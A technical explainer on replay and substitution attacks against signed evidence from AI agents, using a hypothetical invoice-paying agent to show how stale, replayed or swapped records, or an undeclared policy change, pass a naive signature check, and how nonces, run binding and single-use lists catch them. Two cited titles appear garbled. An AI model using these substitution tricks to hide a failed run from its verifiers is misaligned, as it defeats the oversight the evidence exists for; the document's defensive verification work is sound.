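# Replay and substitution attacks on signed evidence from autonomous systems, and how verifiers can tell them apart

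## What signed evidence contains and what a signature proves

An AI agent or other autonomous system can pay invoices, edit files and call other programs unsupervised. Its operator can keep signed evidence, meaning digitally signed statements about the system's behaviour, so that others can check afterwards what it did. This evidence concerns a run, which is one bounded execution of the system on one task, with its own identifier. A pre-commitment is signed before the run and fixes the task, the configuration and any other conditions. A run record is the signed account of what then happened, including the outcome. A verifier, which may be a company or a program, checks both and returns a verdict.

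Evidence can mislead even when every signature on it is valid. In a replay, someone presents genuine evidence that has already been used as if it were new. In a substitution, someone replaces the correct record with a genuine one from another run. Neither attack involves forgery, so a test for forgery does not detect it.

### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. For a sound function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. Signed evidence can include a digest in place of material that is too long or too confidential to include, such as the operator's instructions or a tool's output. A configuration digest is a hash of the model, prompt, tools and policy, the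 components that determine the system's behaviour.

Hash functions work on bytes, so two programs that write the same data with the fields in a different order get different digests. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed format for records of agent actions, therefore requires programs to write the data in one fixed way whenever they hash or sign it.

A digital signature requires a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes the signature over a particular string of bytes, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check uses only the bytes, the signature and the public key, and the result is either valid or invalid.

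A commitment fixes a value now for comparison later. If an operator publishes the digest of its instructions today, it cannot pass off different instructions tomorrow as the ones it had in force. (A bare digest does not hide a value with few possibilities, such as a payment amount, because a reader can hash every candidate. Schemes that need secrecy mix in a random value first.)

A nonce is an unpredictable value used only once. The verifier sends it as a challenge and the signer includes it in the signed bytes, so the resulting statement cannot be older than the nonce. The word has other meanings in cryptography, which causes confusion. *REIM* (2026), an IETF working-group draft on remote attestation, distinguishes the attestation nonce, which is meant to demonstrate freshness, from the random numbers used inside some signature algorithms. Those numbers are also called nonces, but they do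 not show that a record is fresh.

In a hash chain, each record includes a digest that depends on the record before it. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, another proposed record format, computes the link for each record like this, where the bars mean that the values follow one another as one string:

`chain hash = SHA-256(content hash || previous chain hash || time of action || agent identifier)`

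Anyone who removes, inserts or reorders a record in the middle of a chain breaks every link after it, unless they can also recompute and re-sign the rest. The end of the chain isn't protected in this way, because if someone drops the last three records, the remaining ones still link correctly. Msebenzi addresses this with an optional checkpoint, a separately signed object that contains the number of records and the hash of the last one.

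A Merkle tree hashes digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root remains. It lets the keeper of a large log prove that one entry is in the log without handing over the others. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines how a log service can register signed statements and issue receipts for them. In its example, the log has eight entries, and the proof for the last one consists of three digests. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log of about a million entries needs twenty.

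### Attester, verifier and relying party

The names for the parties come from remote attestation, in which one computer gives another believable information about its own state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334, sets out the common vocabulary and defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence, which is a set of claims. A claim is a piece of asserted information, often a name with a value. The verifier appraises the evidence under a policy and produces an attestation result. The relying party uses that result to make its own decision, such as whether to admit a device to a network. One organisation can hold several roles at once.

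Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result, and presents that result to one or more relying parties, possibly from a cache. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. Because the attester also holds the result in the passport model, the result can become stale or be replayed, just as the evidence can.

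The attester in this architecture has two parts, a target environment and an attesting environment that measures it. The attesting environment must collect claims in a way that prevents the target from falsifying claims about its own trustworthiness. The evidence must also be securely tied to its target, so that nobody can substitute claims from a different and perhaps healthier environment. This second requirement, stated for devices, is a defence against substitution. For agents, the separation between the two environments is often much weaker. Msebenzi defines the signer as the operator of the software that produced the action, so the party under examination also signs the evidence.

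### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature establishes that someone with access to a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. Kainan and Hershman (2026) similarly write in *Agentic process evidence*, a paper from the software company JFrog, that a signature shows that a configured signer produced the payload, but not that the payload includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. Identifying the signer also depends on knowing where the public key came from. Msebenzi requires a verifier that reports a valid chain to name the key and its origin, because without a key fixed in advance, "valid" means only that the chain is consistent under whichever key came with it.

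A signature does not prove when it was made. The signer chooses any timestamp inside the signed bytes, and Msebenzi forbids verifiers to treat it as evidence of when an action occurred. Ed25519, a common signature algorithm, always produces the same signature from the same key and message, so signing a statement at nine and again at noon produces identical bytes.

Checking the signature also doesn't establish whether the evidence comes from the run the verifier is asking about. The signed bytes may well contain a run identifier, but the signature check processes it like any other data. The identifier helps only if the verifier compares it with the run in question.

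A valid signature does not prove that a record is true. Emirdag defines evidence as showing what the operator recorded and that the record was not altered later, but not that the action was correct or legal. Msebenzi acknowledges that a verifier can detect changes made after signing but not dishonesty at the time of signing. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, considers a signer that writes into its receipt that an outside authority has confirmed a fact. The receipt's signature proves only that the signer asserted this. For independent support, the relying party needs the authority's own signature, under a key that the relying party obtained elsewhere and knows the signer does not control.

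A signature on one record cannot show whether the operator left other records unwritten, so it does not prove that the evidence is complete. Msebenzi requires implementations to record blocked, denied, failed and timed-out actions along with completed ones, because a chain of successes alone could not show that a control had been triggered. This requirement does not ensure that the operator complies, but a witness, a party outside the operator's control that signs or stores a commitment to the evidence, can help.

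### The fields of a pre-commitment and a run record

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) gives one of the more detailed designs for a pre-commitment. The user the agent will act for signs an authorization object, and the signed receipt is added to an append-only log before the agent's software takes control. The receipt contains lists of allowed and denied actions, prohibitions that later operator instructions cannot lift, a time window, and a hash of the operator's instructions. Its identifier is a hash of its contents, so citing the identifier specifies the exact terms. The time window is checked against the log's timestamp rather than the client's clock.

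Nelson also includes a model commitment, a measurement that covers the model's identity and version, the system prompt and the runtime configuration. It is similar to the configuration digest described above. A separate hash covers the descriptions of the tools available to the agent. Both fields are optional, so a receipt can satisfy the format without being tied to a specific model or set of tools.

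The second design, Emirdag's format, records a smaller unit than a run. Each material action, such as a payment or a trade, produces exactly one record, and a session identifier groups the records of one workflow. The operator signs the records, and an independent custodian keeps the log. The table compares the main fields of the two designs.

| What the field settles | Pre-commitment (Nelson) | Run record (Emirdag) |
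| --- | --- | --- |
| Which statement this is | Hash of the receipt's contents | Record identifier, session identifier, sequence number |
| Task | Allowed and denied actions, hash of operator's instructions | Action type, hash of the input |
| Configuration | Model commitment and tool hash, both optional | Agent version string |
| Time | Start and end of validity | Times of action and capture; time of admission to the log, optional |
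| Outcome | None | One of five states, and a hash of the output |
| Authority for the action | User's signature | Authorisation context and reference to a signed statement of intent, both optional |

The agent version string identifies the model and the agent framework, with their versions. Emirdag does not require it to reflect the prompt or the policy, so it can stay the same when either changes. References from the record back to an authorisation are optional, so a record can be complete under the format without referring to any pre-commitment.

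Each Msebenzi record contains a hash that identifies the requested action and a field meant to point to the receipt from the check that authorised it. A verifier could then confirm that the authorised request and the recorded one are the same bytes. Msebenzi states that the reference implementation does not do this yet. It fills the field with the record's own hash, which a verifier can recompute but which does not point to the receipt.

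TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, takes a different approach and roots the evidence in hardware. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation is to provide neutral governance. The project page for *TRACE v0.1* (2026) prints a sample record for a payments agent. It contains:

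- the time of issue and the identity of the deployed agent
- the model's name and version, with a digest of its weights
- a measurement of the runtime environment on an AMD processor
- a hash of the policy and a note that the policy was being enforced
- a hash of the tool transcript, with a count of three calls
- the appraisal by a verifier, the address of a registry entry, and a public key.

This covers the configuration far better than a version string does. But the sample has no nonce and no field for a run identifier, and its subject is the deployed agent, which might perform thousands of runs. The sample's dates are also inconsistent. Its issue time, a Unix timestamp, converts to 23 June 2025, while the registry address contains the date 23 June 2026. These are presumably placeholder values that nobody compared, but a signature over them would still verify.

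### Drafts and standards

Most of these formats are proposals. The documents by Nelson, Emirdag, Msebenzi and Farley are individual Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless the author renews them. The IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress. Emirdag's April 2026 version expires on 15 October 2026. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an Internet-Draft on records of agent conversations, builds on the same attestation and log architectures. Kainan and Hershman (October 2026) describe TRACE version 0.2 as also a draft, awaiting ratification.

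The supply-chain log architecture, RFC 9943, is an adopted standard. The IETF published it in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the entry level of its standards track. It specifies how to register a signed statement and prove the registration, but not what the statement contains. RFC 9334 has IETF consensus but is Informational, so it supplies vocabulary and a model. None of the agent-specific formats described here is an adopted standard for a pre-commitment or a run record, so anyone writing a verifier for one of them should expect the field names to change.

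### Two runs of an invoice-paying agent

In this hypothetical example, an agent pays invoices, and its operator holds the key that signs both the pre-commitments and the run records. The agent runs twice under the same configuration, called A, and each run ends with a check of the payment against the invoice. Under the rules, a pre-commitment can be at most 10 minutes old when its run starts.

| | Run 41 | Run 42 |
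| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing of the pre-commitment | 13:58 | 14:04 |
| Start of the run | 14:00 | 14:05 |
| End of the run | 14:03 | 14:08 |
| Age of the pre-commitment at the start | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Configuration | A | A |
| Result of the check | Passed | Failed |

For run 42, the verifier also sends a challenge at 14:04, the same minute the operator signs the pre-commitment. Both pre-commitments are well within the limit, and both runs are honest. Run 42 failed, and its record shows that.

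Now take a verifier that somebody wrote in an afternoon. It receives a pre-commitment and a run record, and accepts them if three conditions hold:

1. The signature on the pre-commitment is valid under the operator's key.
2. The signature on the run record is valid under the operator's key.
3. Both statements name the same task, "pay invoice".

Acceptance here means that the verifier takes the evidence as genuine. The relying party then reads the outcome from the record. The verifier accepts the two statements from run 41, and the relying party sees a pass. It also accepts the two from run 42, and the relying party sees a failure. Both answers are right, so a developer who tested the verifier on these two cases would find no fault. The verifier would also reject a forged or altered statement.

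The program never reads the times, so it does not enforce the 10-minute rule. It also ignores the run number, the challenge and the configuration digest. Its result depends only on the key and the task name, which are the same for runs 41 and 42.

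## How old or swapped evidence passes a signature check

The verifier in the invoice example judged both honest runs correctly. It fails when someone gives it genuine statements that are too old or belong to another run. A stronger signature algorithm would not help.

The usual definition of a signature scheme explains why. As lecture slides from George Mason University set it out, a scheme consists of three algorithms. One generates a key pair, one signs a message with the private key, and one, here called Vrfy, takes the public key, a message and a signature and outputs 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. For every message m and every key pair (pk, sk) from the first algorithm,

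`Vrfy(pk, m, Sign(sk, m)) = 1`

The verification equation holds however late or often someone presents the message. If the signature on run 41's record verifies at 14:03, it also verifies at 14:08 and a year later. The outcome changes only when the verifier stops accepting the key, a decision made outside the algorithm.

### Why a replay is not a forgery

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, described the kind of security that cryptographers now expect of a signature scheme. The definition takes the form of a game:

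1. The attacker receives the public key.
2. The attacker chooses messages one after another and receives a valid signature on each. Every choice can depend on the signatures so far.
3. The attacker outputs a message and a signature.

The attacker wins if the signature is valid and the message is not one of those from step 2. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. In the words of the 1988 abstract, the attacker cannot forge the signature of "even a single additional message".

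If the attacker returns a message from step 2 with its signature, the signature is valid, but this does not count as a win because the message is not an additional one. Without this exclusion, an attacker could beat any scheme by requesting one signature and handing it back. A proof that a scheme is unforgeable therefore does not cover replay. Replay and substitution use only statements that the invoice operator has already signed, and all of those belong to step 2.

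The same holds for message authentication codes (MACs), in which sender and receiver share a secret key and the sender attaches a short tag to each message. Slides from the University of Edinburgh (2023) give the example of an attacker who sends the message "Send 100 GBP to A" ten times. The tag is valid every time. According to the slides, no stateless mechanism can prevent replay. A stateless verifier keeps no record of earlier checks, so it cannot treat the second copy differently from the first. A clock lets it reject old messages, but it still cannot distinguish between two copies that arrive within the permitted time.

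Under a stronger definition, a new tag on an old message also counts as a forgery. Slides from the University of Illinois Chicago introduce this definition as desirable for protection against replay, although an exact copy still doesn't count as a forgery. The stronger definition matters when a verifier detects repeats by keeping a list of the tags or signatures it has accepted. If an attacker could turn one valid signature into another on the same message, the second signature would not be on the list, and the verifier would accept the old message as new.

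*ZK-ACE* (Wang, 2026) specifies an authorisation protocol for ledgers and argues separately for its resistance to forgery, substitution and replay. The protocol uses zero-knowledge proofs in place of ordinary signatures, but the same division applies to signed evidence. Resistance to forgery depends on an attacker being unable to recover a secret or to prove knowledge of it without having it. Resistance to substitution depends on tying each proof to one action, one target and one sequence number. Resistance to replay depends on the ledger recording each value it has consumed and rejecting a second use. The ledger must check and record the value in a single transaction, and Wang states that stateless verification cannot replace the list of consumed values.

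*Replay-Bound Evidence* (2026), a discussion draft on records of AI agents' actions, also lists signing and replay protection as separate requirements. It calls for a nonce or sequence number for each subject and requires that verification work offline. It is hard to fully prevent replay offline. A sequence number lets an offline verifier detect a repeat among the records it holds, but the verifier cannot find out whether someone else has already accepted the same statement.

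### Six cases the naive verifier accepts

Each of the six cases below changes one thing about run 42. The first four break a rule or mislead the relying party, and the last two are innocent. The naive verifier accepts all six because in each, both signatures are valid and both statements name the task "pay invoice".

| Case | Pre-commitment presented | Age when run 42 starts | Run record presented | What a closer look would find |
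| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stale pre-commitment | Run 42's, signed at 09:00 | 305 minutes | Run 42's | Older than the 10-minute limit |
| Replay | Run 41's, signed at 13:58 | 7 minutes | Run 42's | Already used, and for another run |
| Substitution | Run 42's, signed at 14:04 | 1 minute | Run 41's | Record of another run |
| Undeclared configuration change | Run 42's, for configuration A | 1 minute | Run 42's, showing configuration B | Digests differ without explanation |
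| Declared configuration change | Run 42's, for A, with a signed notice of the change to B | 1 minute | Run 42's, showing B | Digests differ as the notice states |
| Restart | Run 42's, presented a second time | 3 minutes at the restart | Run 42's | Used twice by the same run |

In the stale case, the verifier sends its challenge for run 42 at 09:00. The operator signs the pre-commitment at once, but the job waits in a queue until 14:05. The pre-commitment names the right run and configuration, contains the right challenge, and has not been used before. However, it cannot reflect any change made during those five hours, such as a supplier changing its bank details or a manager withdrawing approval. Comparing the challenge would not expose the delay, because the challenge is as old as the pre-commitment.

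In the replay, run 42 keeps its original times, but someone presents run 41's pre-commitment for it. One approval now covers two payments, and run 42 goes ahead without any commitment to its own conditions. Adding the 10-minute rule to the verifier would not catch the replay, because the pre-commitment is only 7 minutes old. The replay shows in the run number, the missing 14:04 challenge, and the earlier use at 14:00.

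The substitution hides a bad result. Run 42 failed its check against the invoice, so somebody withholds its record and files run 41's record with the genuine pre-commitment for run 42. The relying party reads "passed". The times are a clue, since run 41 began at 14:00, four minutes before the operator signed the pre-commitment for run 42. But a careless age test that subtracts the signing time from the start time gives minus 4 minutes, which is less than 10, so the substituted record also passes. A list of used records won't catch the substitution if nobody had filed run 41's record before.

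In the undeclared configuration change, the pre-commitment contains the digest of configuration A, but someone has since created configuration B by replacing the policy with one that lets the agent pay suppliers outside the approved list. The measuring software records B's digest correctly, so the evidence contains both digests, each validly signed. The naive verifier does not compare them, and the relying party takes the result as information about A.

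Such a change can matter even when nobody intends it. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested whether other parties could reproduce the steps of an AI workflow. In an early run, the program that called the language model inherited settings from the machine it ran on, which pushed two honest answers to the same question 0.95 apart on a measure of difference in meaning. After fixing the prompt, Alimoğlu calibrated a threshold of 0.608 for treating two answers as equivalent, well below that earlier difference.

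A declared change produces the same pair of digests. Just after signing the pre-commitment, the operator finds a fault in one of the agent's tools, installs the corrected version, and signs a notice that run 42 will use B instead of A. A verifier that only compares the digests would reject this honest repair along with the undeclared policy change. To tell them apart, the verifier must also look for a notice and check that it applies to this run and this change.

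In the restart, run 42 begins at 14:05, its server crashes at 14:06, and the agent starts again at 14:07 with the same pre-commitment. The run number, challenge and configuration are all correct. The restart resembles a replay only because it uses the pre-commitment a second time, but a verifier that allows each pre-commitment one use would reject it.

Alimoğlu's protocol cannot express retries, as the paper acknowledges. It computes an identifier from the workflow, the step's position in it, and the input. Its registry accepts only one commitment per identifier from each recorder, the party that ran the step, so a second attempt on the same input collides with the first. Accepting every restart would be risky too, because the server may have crashed after the payment went out. The Edinburgh slides leave the treatment of a repeated message to the application, and for an agent that moves money,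 the right treatment probably depends on how far the first attempt got.

### Syverson's taxonomy of replay attacks

Researchers studied these problems in authentication protocols long before anyone signed records of AI agents. Syverson's 1994 paper *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* classifies the attacks by where a message comes from and where it goes. The paper defines replay broadly, as capturing all or part of a message to use later, whether or not the original arrived. Under this definition, substitution is a form of replay, and so is using a pre-commitment that somebody deliberately held back.

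By origin, Syverson distinguishes:

- run-external attacks, which take a message from another run of the protocol. They are interleavings if the attack requires the two runs to overlap, and classic replays if it does not.
- run-internal attacks, which reuse a message from the current run.

By destination, he distinguishes:

- deflections, in which the message goes to someone other than the intended recipient. A deflection back to the sender is a reflection, and the alternative is a deflection to a third party.
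- straight replays, in which the intended recipient gets the message, but late.

Combining the three kinds of origin with the three kinds of destination gives nine classes.

For the invoice agent, one run of the protocol is the sequence of challenge, pre-commitment, execution and record. The replay and the substitution both bring a statement from run 41 into run 42 after run 41 has ended, so both are classic replays. The configuration change doesn't fit the taxonomy, because every message comes from the right run and reaches the right recipient. The restart is run-internal if the second attempt still counts as run 42, and run-external otherwise. The designer of an evidence format therefore has to decide whether a run identifier covers one attempt or several.

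Syverson used the taxonomy to assess common defences. Freshness tests alone help only against classic replays, apart from helping to decide when a message has expired. Tying messages to a particular run helps only against run-external attacks. Naming the sender and recipient can stop deflections but not straight replays. He concludes that freshness and ties to a run are both relevant, but that even together they do not rule out every replay.

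Run 41's pre-commitment passes the 10-minute rule when it is replayed in run 42, but it is not fresh by the usual standard in the protocol literature, which requires a message to date from after the start of the current protocol run. The protocol run for run 42 starts with the challenge at 14:04, and the pre-commitment dates from 13:58. An age limit is a looser test, and it fails here because the limit is longer than the gap between the two runs.

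Syverson's example of an interleaving shows how an attacker can obtain a message that is both genuine and fresh. Ann and Bob want to agree on a session key with the help of a server. Bob expects a packet, encrypted under a key he shares with the server, that contains Ann's name, the new session key and Bob's own nonce. The attacker, Eve, cannot make that packet, so she gets Bob to make it. While the first run is still open, she starts a second one with him in Ann's name and sends Ann's nonce and Bob's nonce joined together in place of a single nonce. Bob encrypts Ann's name and the joined value for the server under the same key. Eve intercepts the result and sends it back to him in the first run, where he mistakes Ann's nonce for the session key. Eve knows that nonce because it was sent unencrypted. The attack assumes that Bob notices neither the double length of the "nonce" nor the use of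 a nonce as a key.

Something similar could happen with signed evidence if an attacker can start runs. While run 42 is failing, the attacker has the agent pay an easy invoice as run 43, and then files run 43's passing record for run 42. The record is only minutes old, and it dates from after run 42's challenge. An age limit would not expose the swap, but a comparison of run numbers would. (Strictly, this is again a classic replay, because the trick doesn't depend on the overlap. The overlap only makes the record look more convincing.)

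Deflection to a third party matters when there are several verifiers. Suppose an auditor and an insurer keep separate lists of the pre-commitments they have accepted. Someone can present the same pre-commitment to the auditor for run 41 and to the insurer for run 42, and neither list will show a repeat.

### Agreement and injective agreement

Syverson classified attacks, and Lowe's *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (1997) ranked the guarantees a protocol can give against them. *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2023) restates Lowe's hierarchy in formulas and applies an extended version to remote attestation.

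The formulas use two events. Running(R, I, n) means that the responder R has done its part of the protocol with the initiator I, using the data n. Commit(I, R, n) means that the initiator has finished and believes that it dealt with R on that data. For signed evidence, the verifier is the initiator, and the system that produces the statements is the responder. The four guarantees, from weakest to strongest, are:

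| Guarantee | What must be true whenever Commit(I, R, n) occurs |
| --- | --- |
| Aliveness | R has done its part at some time, with anyone and on any data |
| Weak agreement | R has done its part with I, perhaps on other data |
| Non-injective agreement | Running(R, I, n) has occurred, so both sides have the same data |
| Injective agreement | Running(R, I, n) has occurred, and there is no other Commit with the same n |

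*Injective Synchronisation* (Cremers, Mauw and de Vink, 2006) illustrates the last step with an electronic car key that sends an encrypted unlock signal. An intruder cannot construct the signal, so when the car receives one, the key must have produced it at some time. But an intruder who has recorded the signal can replay it to open the car whenever they like. An injective guarantee prevents this by requiring each unlocking to match its own press of the key.

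Binding, the signed link between a piece of evidence and one run, one pre-commitment and one configuration, corresponds to agreement, and single use corresponds to injectivity. Which attacks agreement rules out depends on what the data n includes. The naive verifier agrees with the operator's system only on the task name. That agreement still holds when the verifier accepts run 41's record for run 42, because an honest run with the task "pay invoice" did take place. If n also includes the run identifier, the substitution violates agreement, and if n includes the configuration digest, so does the change to B. Injectivity also depends on n, since a verifier that applied single use to the task name alone would reject the honest run 42 because run 41 had already paid an invoice.

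The replay can violate either guarantee. If the pre-commitment includes its run identifier and the verifier compares it, agreement fails because one side has 41 and the other has 42. If the format has no run identifiers, the verifier can still detect that two acceptances rest on a single pre-commitment, which violates injectivity. Enforcing single use does not replace binding a record to its run, because if nobody has filed run 41's record before, someone can file it first for run 42, and each acceptance still matches exactly one run.

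Lowe's two forms of agreement also require the responder to know who the initiator is. Operators often can't meet this requirement because they may not know who will read their evidence, so Wilson and colleagues define one-way versions that drop it. In their analysis of attestation, one-way non-injective agreement protects against tampering with the measurements, and one-way injective agreement protects against replay. They also show that an earlier verification of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web connections, proved a property that matches their one-way non-injective agreement. That proof therefore does not rule out replay, though this does not mean that an attacker can replay TLS sessions.

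Injective agreement still allows preplay, in which an attacker obtains the answer before the verifier asks for it. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a protocol that identifies each run by a counter. The invoice agent's run numbers have the same weakness, because anyone can guess that 43 comes after 42. If the operator's system answers all requests, an attacker could request a pre-commitment for run 43 at noon and keep it until the verifier asks. Wilson and colleagues exclude preplay by defining recent injective agreement, under which the responder must act after the initiator starts and before it finishes. They prove that a protocol with injective agreement also has recent injective agreement if the initiator starts each run with a nonce that has not appeared in any earlier step.

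The stale pre-commitment satisfies even recent injective agreement. The verifier sent its challenge at 09:00, the operator signed after that, and the verifier accepted the evidence in the afternoon. These events are in the right order, and the pre-commitment matches one run. Recent injective agreement sets no limit in minutes, so the 10-minute rule has to come from the verifier's own policy.

### What an attacker can do without the signing key

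None of the four bad cases requires the signing key. Formal analyses of protocols often assume a Dolev-Yao attacker, named after the two researchers who proposed the model in 1983. In Wilson and colleagues' version, the attacker can intercept, alter and remove any message and send new ones, but cannot produce a signature without the key. Real attackers usually need far fewer capabilities.

To replay run 41's pre-commitment, an attacker needs a copy of it and a way to present it as run 42's. The copy may be easy to get, because operators keep evidence so that others can read it later. If the evidence is in a public log, any reader can copy it. Encrypting the evidence in transit does not stop someone with legitimate access to the archive.

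Substitution also requires some control of the channel, because the attacker must either stop run 42's record from reaching the verifier or get the substitute accepted first. An employee who files the evidence but cannot sign it has both access to the evidence and control of the channel. Syverson counts legitimate participants who misuse the system as attackers, along with outside intruders.

A pre-commitment can become stale without any attacker, as in the queue. Someone who controls the channel or scheduler can also cause the delay deliberately, for example by holding a job until the manager who would have objected has gone home. The verifier receives the same evidence in both cases, so it cannot infer intent.

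To change the prompt, a tool or the policy after the operator has signed the pre-commitment, an attacker must control the runtime, the environment in which the agent executes. The evidence shows the change only if the attacker does not also control the software that measures and signs. Wilson and colleagues assume that an attacker may compromise an attested device, but that a small attestation component with its own key continues to report accurately. If the attacker also controls the measurement, the record can contain the digest of the signed configuration while a different one is running, and comparing the digests will not reveal the change.

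An attacker who compromises the runtime may also be able to send statements to a signing service and get valid signatures on false records without seeing the key. This is not forgery under the 1988 definition either, because that definition lets the attacker request signatures on any message. An operator who holds the key can sign a false record directly.

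## Tests of freshness

The naive verifier checks neither how old a pre-commitment is nor whether it has been used before. An age limit exposes the stale pre-commitment from 09:00. To detect the pre-commitment replayed from run 41, a verifier has to keep a record of what it has accepted, or send a new challenge for each run and check that the response contains it.

Evidence is fresh if it is recent enough for its present use or was produced after a given event. RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, lists three ways to estimate when a signer produced its evidence: synchronised clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers. The verifier compares the estimate with a limit it sets itself. The signer's state can change a moment after it signs, so any freshness test can only shorten the period in which a change may go unnoticed.

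### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

With timestamps, the signer reads its own clock and includes the time in the signed bytes. The verifier subtracts this time from its own clock reading, or from the start of the run, and compares the result with the limit. It doesn't need to store anything about earlier checks, and nobody has to send a message first. The weak point is the signer's clock. If it runs five minutes slow, a new pre-commitment looks five minutes old, and if it runs fast, an old one looks newer than it is. A dishonest signer can also write a future time and hold the pre-commitment until then. RFC 9334 therefore calls for a reason to trust the clock. It adds that many trusted execution environments (isolated areas of a processor that run protected code) only have access to a clock outside the protected area.

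An age test needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. If the invoice verifier allows one minute of clock error, its rule becomes

`−1 minute ≤ start of run − time of signing ≤ 11 minutes`

The substitution, which gives an age of −4 minutes, now fails.

With nonces, the verifier stores each challenge and the time it was sent, so the signer needs no clock. The signer copies the challenge into the bytes it signs. When the pre-commitment arrives, the verifier checks whether it contains one of the open challenges. Run 41's pre-commitment fails this test if it is replayed in run 42, because it lacks the 14:04 challenge.

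The stale pre-commitment passes the nonce test because its 09:00 challenge is genuine. A nonce has no time limit, so the verifier has to add one, counted from when it sent the challenge. This count is cautious because it can overstate the pre-commitment's age, since a signer may answer long after the challenge arrives. Nonces also require both parties to be online at the same time.

A signature can also be newer than the facts it covers. RFC 9334 gives the example of a device that measures itself when it starts and saves the results until a verifier sends a nonce. The signed statement then contains a new nonce and old measurements. "The verification.* Constraint Family" (Krausz, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft on checking factual claims before an agent acts on them, counts the age of evidence from when it was retrieved, separately from the age of the signature.

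Epoch identifiers are values that a distributor sends to signers and verifiers at regular intervals. The signer includes the latest one in its evidence, and the verifier compares it with the last few it received. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the verifier's storage doesn't grow with the number of signers, because they all use the same identifier. A new identifier doesn't reach everyone at once, so the verifier usually accepts the previous one too. Otherwise it would reject fresh evidence around every change.

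Suppose the distributor issues an identifier every five minutes, at 13:55, 14:00 and 14:05, and the verifier accepts the current and previous ones. The maximum age it accepts varies between 5 and 10 minutes, depending on how far the current epoch has run. Run 41's pre-commitment dates from the 13:55 epoch and expires at 14:05, just as run 42 starts. The verifier would have accepted the copy a minute earlier. It cannot use the identifier to tell first use from second, because every pre-commitment from the same epoch contains the same identifier.

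RFC 9334 warns that an attacker can also delay the distribution of epoch identifiers, which can keep a verifier in a past epoch where old evidence still looks current. Signing the identifiers prevents forgery but not delay.

### Single use needs stored state

The 10-minute limit catches the stale pre-commitment but misses the replay, which is only 7 minutes old. A 5-minute limit would catch this replay, but someone could present the copy at 14:02, when it is 4 minutes old. The shorter limit would also reject an honest run that had waited 6 minutes in a queue. No limit solves the problem, because an honest first use and a copy presented one second later are almost the same age.

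A verifier that relies on nonces needs to keep a list of them. If it sends the nonces as challenges, it can list the open ones and delete each when a valid answer arrives. If it loses this list, it rejects honest answers. If the signer chooses the nonce, the verifier keeps a list of used nonces instead, and losing that list makes it accept replays. A nonce chosen by the signer also does not show when the evidence was signed, because the signer could have chosen it at any time.

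The verifier must check the list and update it in a single operation. Suppose two copies of run 42's pre-commitment reach two verifier processes at 14:05. Process A looks up the nonce and finds nothing. Process B looks it up before A has written its entry, and also finds nothing. Both accept. A database prevents this if it allows each combination of signer and nonce only once:

```
begin transaction and take the write lock
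    now = verifier's clock
    if the signature, run number or age at "now" is wrong:
        roll back and reject
    insert (signer, nonce, time to delete) into used_nonces
    if that signer and nonce are already there:
        roll back and reject as used
    insert a receipt for this acceptance
commit
return "accepted"
```

The program checks the signature before it adds the nonce to the list. Otherwise, anyone who had seen run 42's nonce could use it up by sending a message that contains it but has no valid signature. The program returns its answer only after committing the new entry, so a crash cannot leave an accepted message whose nonce is missing from the list.

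It also reads the clock after taking the lock, to avoid a fault that Wang found in *ZeroGate* (2026), a study of a software gate that checks an agent's actions before releasing them. The gate originally read the clock before waiting for the lock, so an approval could expire during the wait and still count as valid. A test that held the lock until an approval expired exposed the fault. Wang corrected it and repeated the cloud and fault experiments.

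### How long nonces should be, and how long to keep them

Among q random nonces there are about q²/2 pairs, and any given pair of b-bit values coincides with probability 1/2^b. The probability of at least one collision is therefore about

`q² / 2^(b+1)`

as long as the result is small. For 10,000 nonces of 32 bits, this gives 100,000,000 / 8,589,934,592, or about 1.2%. With 100,000 nonces the estimate exceeds 1 and no longer works as a probability, and a more exact calculation gives 69%. At 128 bits, the estimate for 10,000 nonces is about 1.5 × 10⁻³¹, and even a trillion nonces bring it only to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

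The same counting of pairs gives the expected number of collisions among shortened hashes. Khan (2026) tested this in *Proof-Gated Publication* with hashes cut to 24 bits. Tens of thousands of distinct inputs produced 188 collisions, against a prediction of 190.

If a new nonce matches one on the list of used nonces, the verifier mistakes an honest pre-commitment for a replay. If a new challenge repeats an old one, an attacker can replay the old answer successfully. Short challenges also help an attacker who prepares answers in advance. An attacker who gets the operator's system to sign a million pre-commitments, each on a different 32-bit value, has a 0.02% chance of holding the answer to the next challenge, and can try again with each later one. Longer challenges don't help if the random number generator restarts from the same seed and repeats its output.

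The verifier must keep a used nonce for as long as the age test would accept the pre-commitment, which is the validity period plus the allowed clock error, counted from its signing time. With 10 minutes of validity and one minute of error, run 42's pre-commitment, signed at 14:04, passes the age test until 14:15. If the verifier deleted the nonce at 14:14, it would accept a copy of the pre-commitment for another minute.

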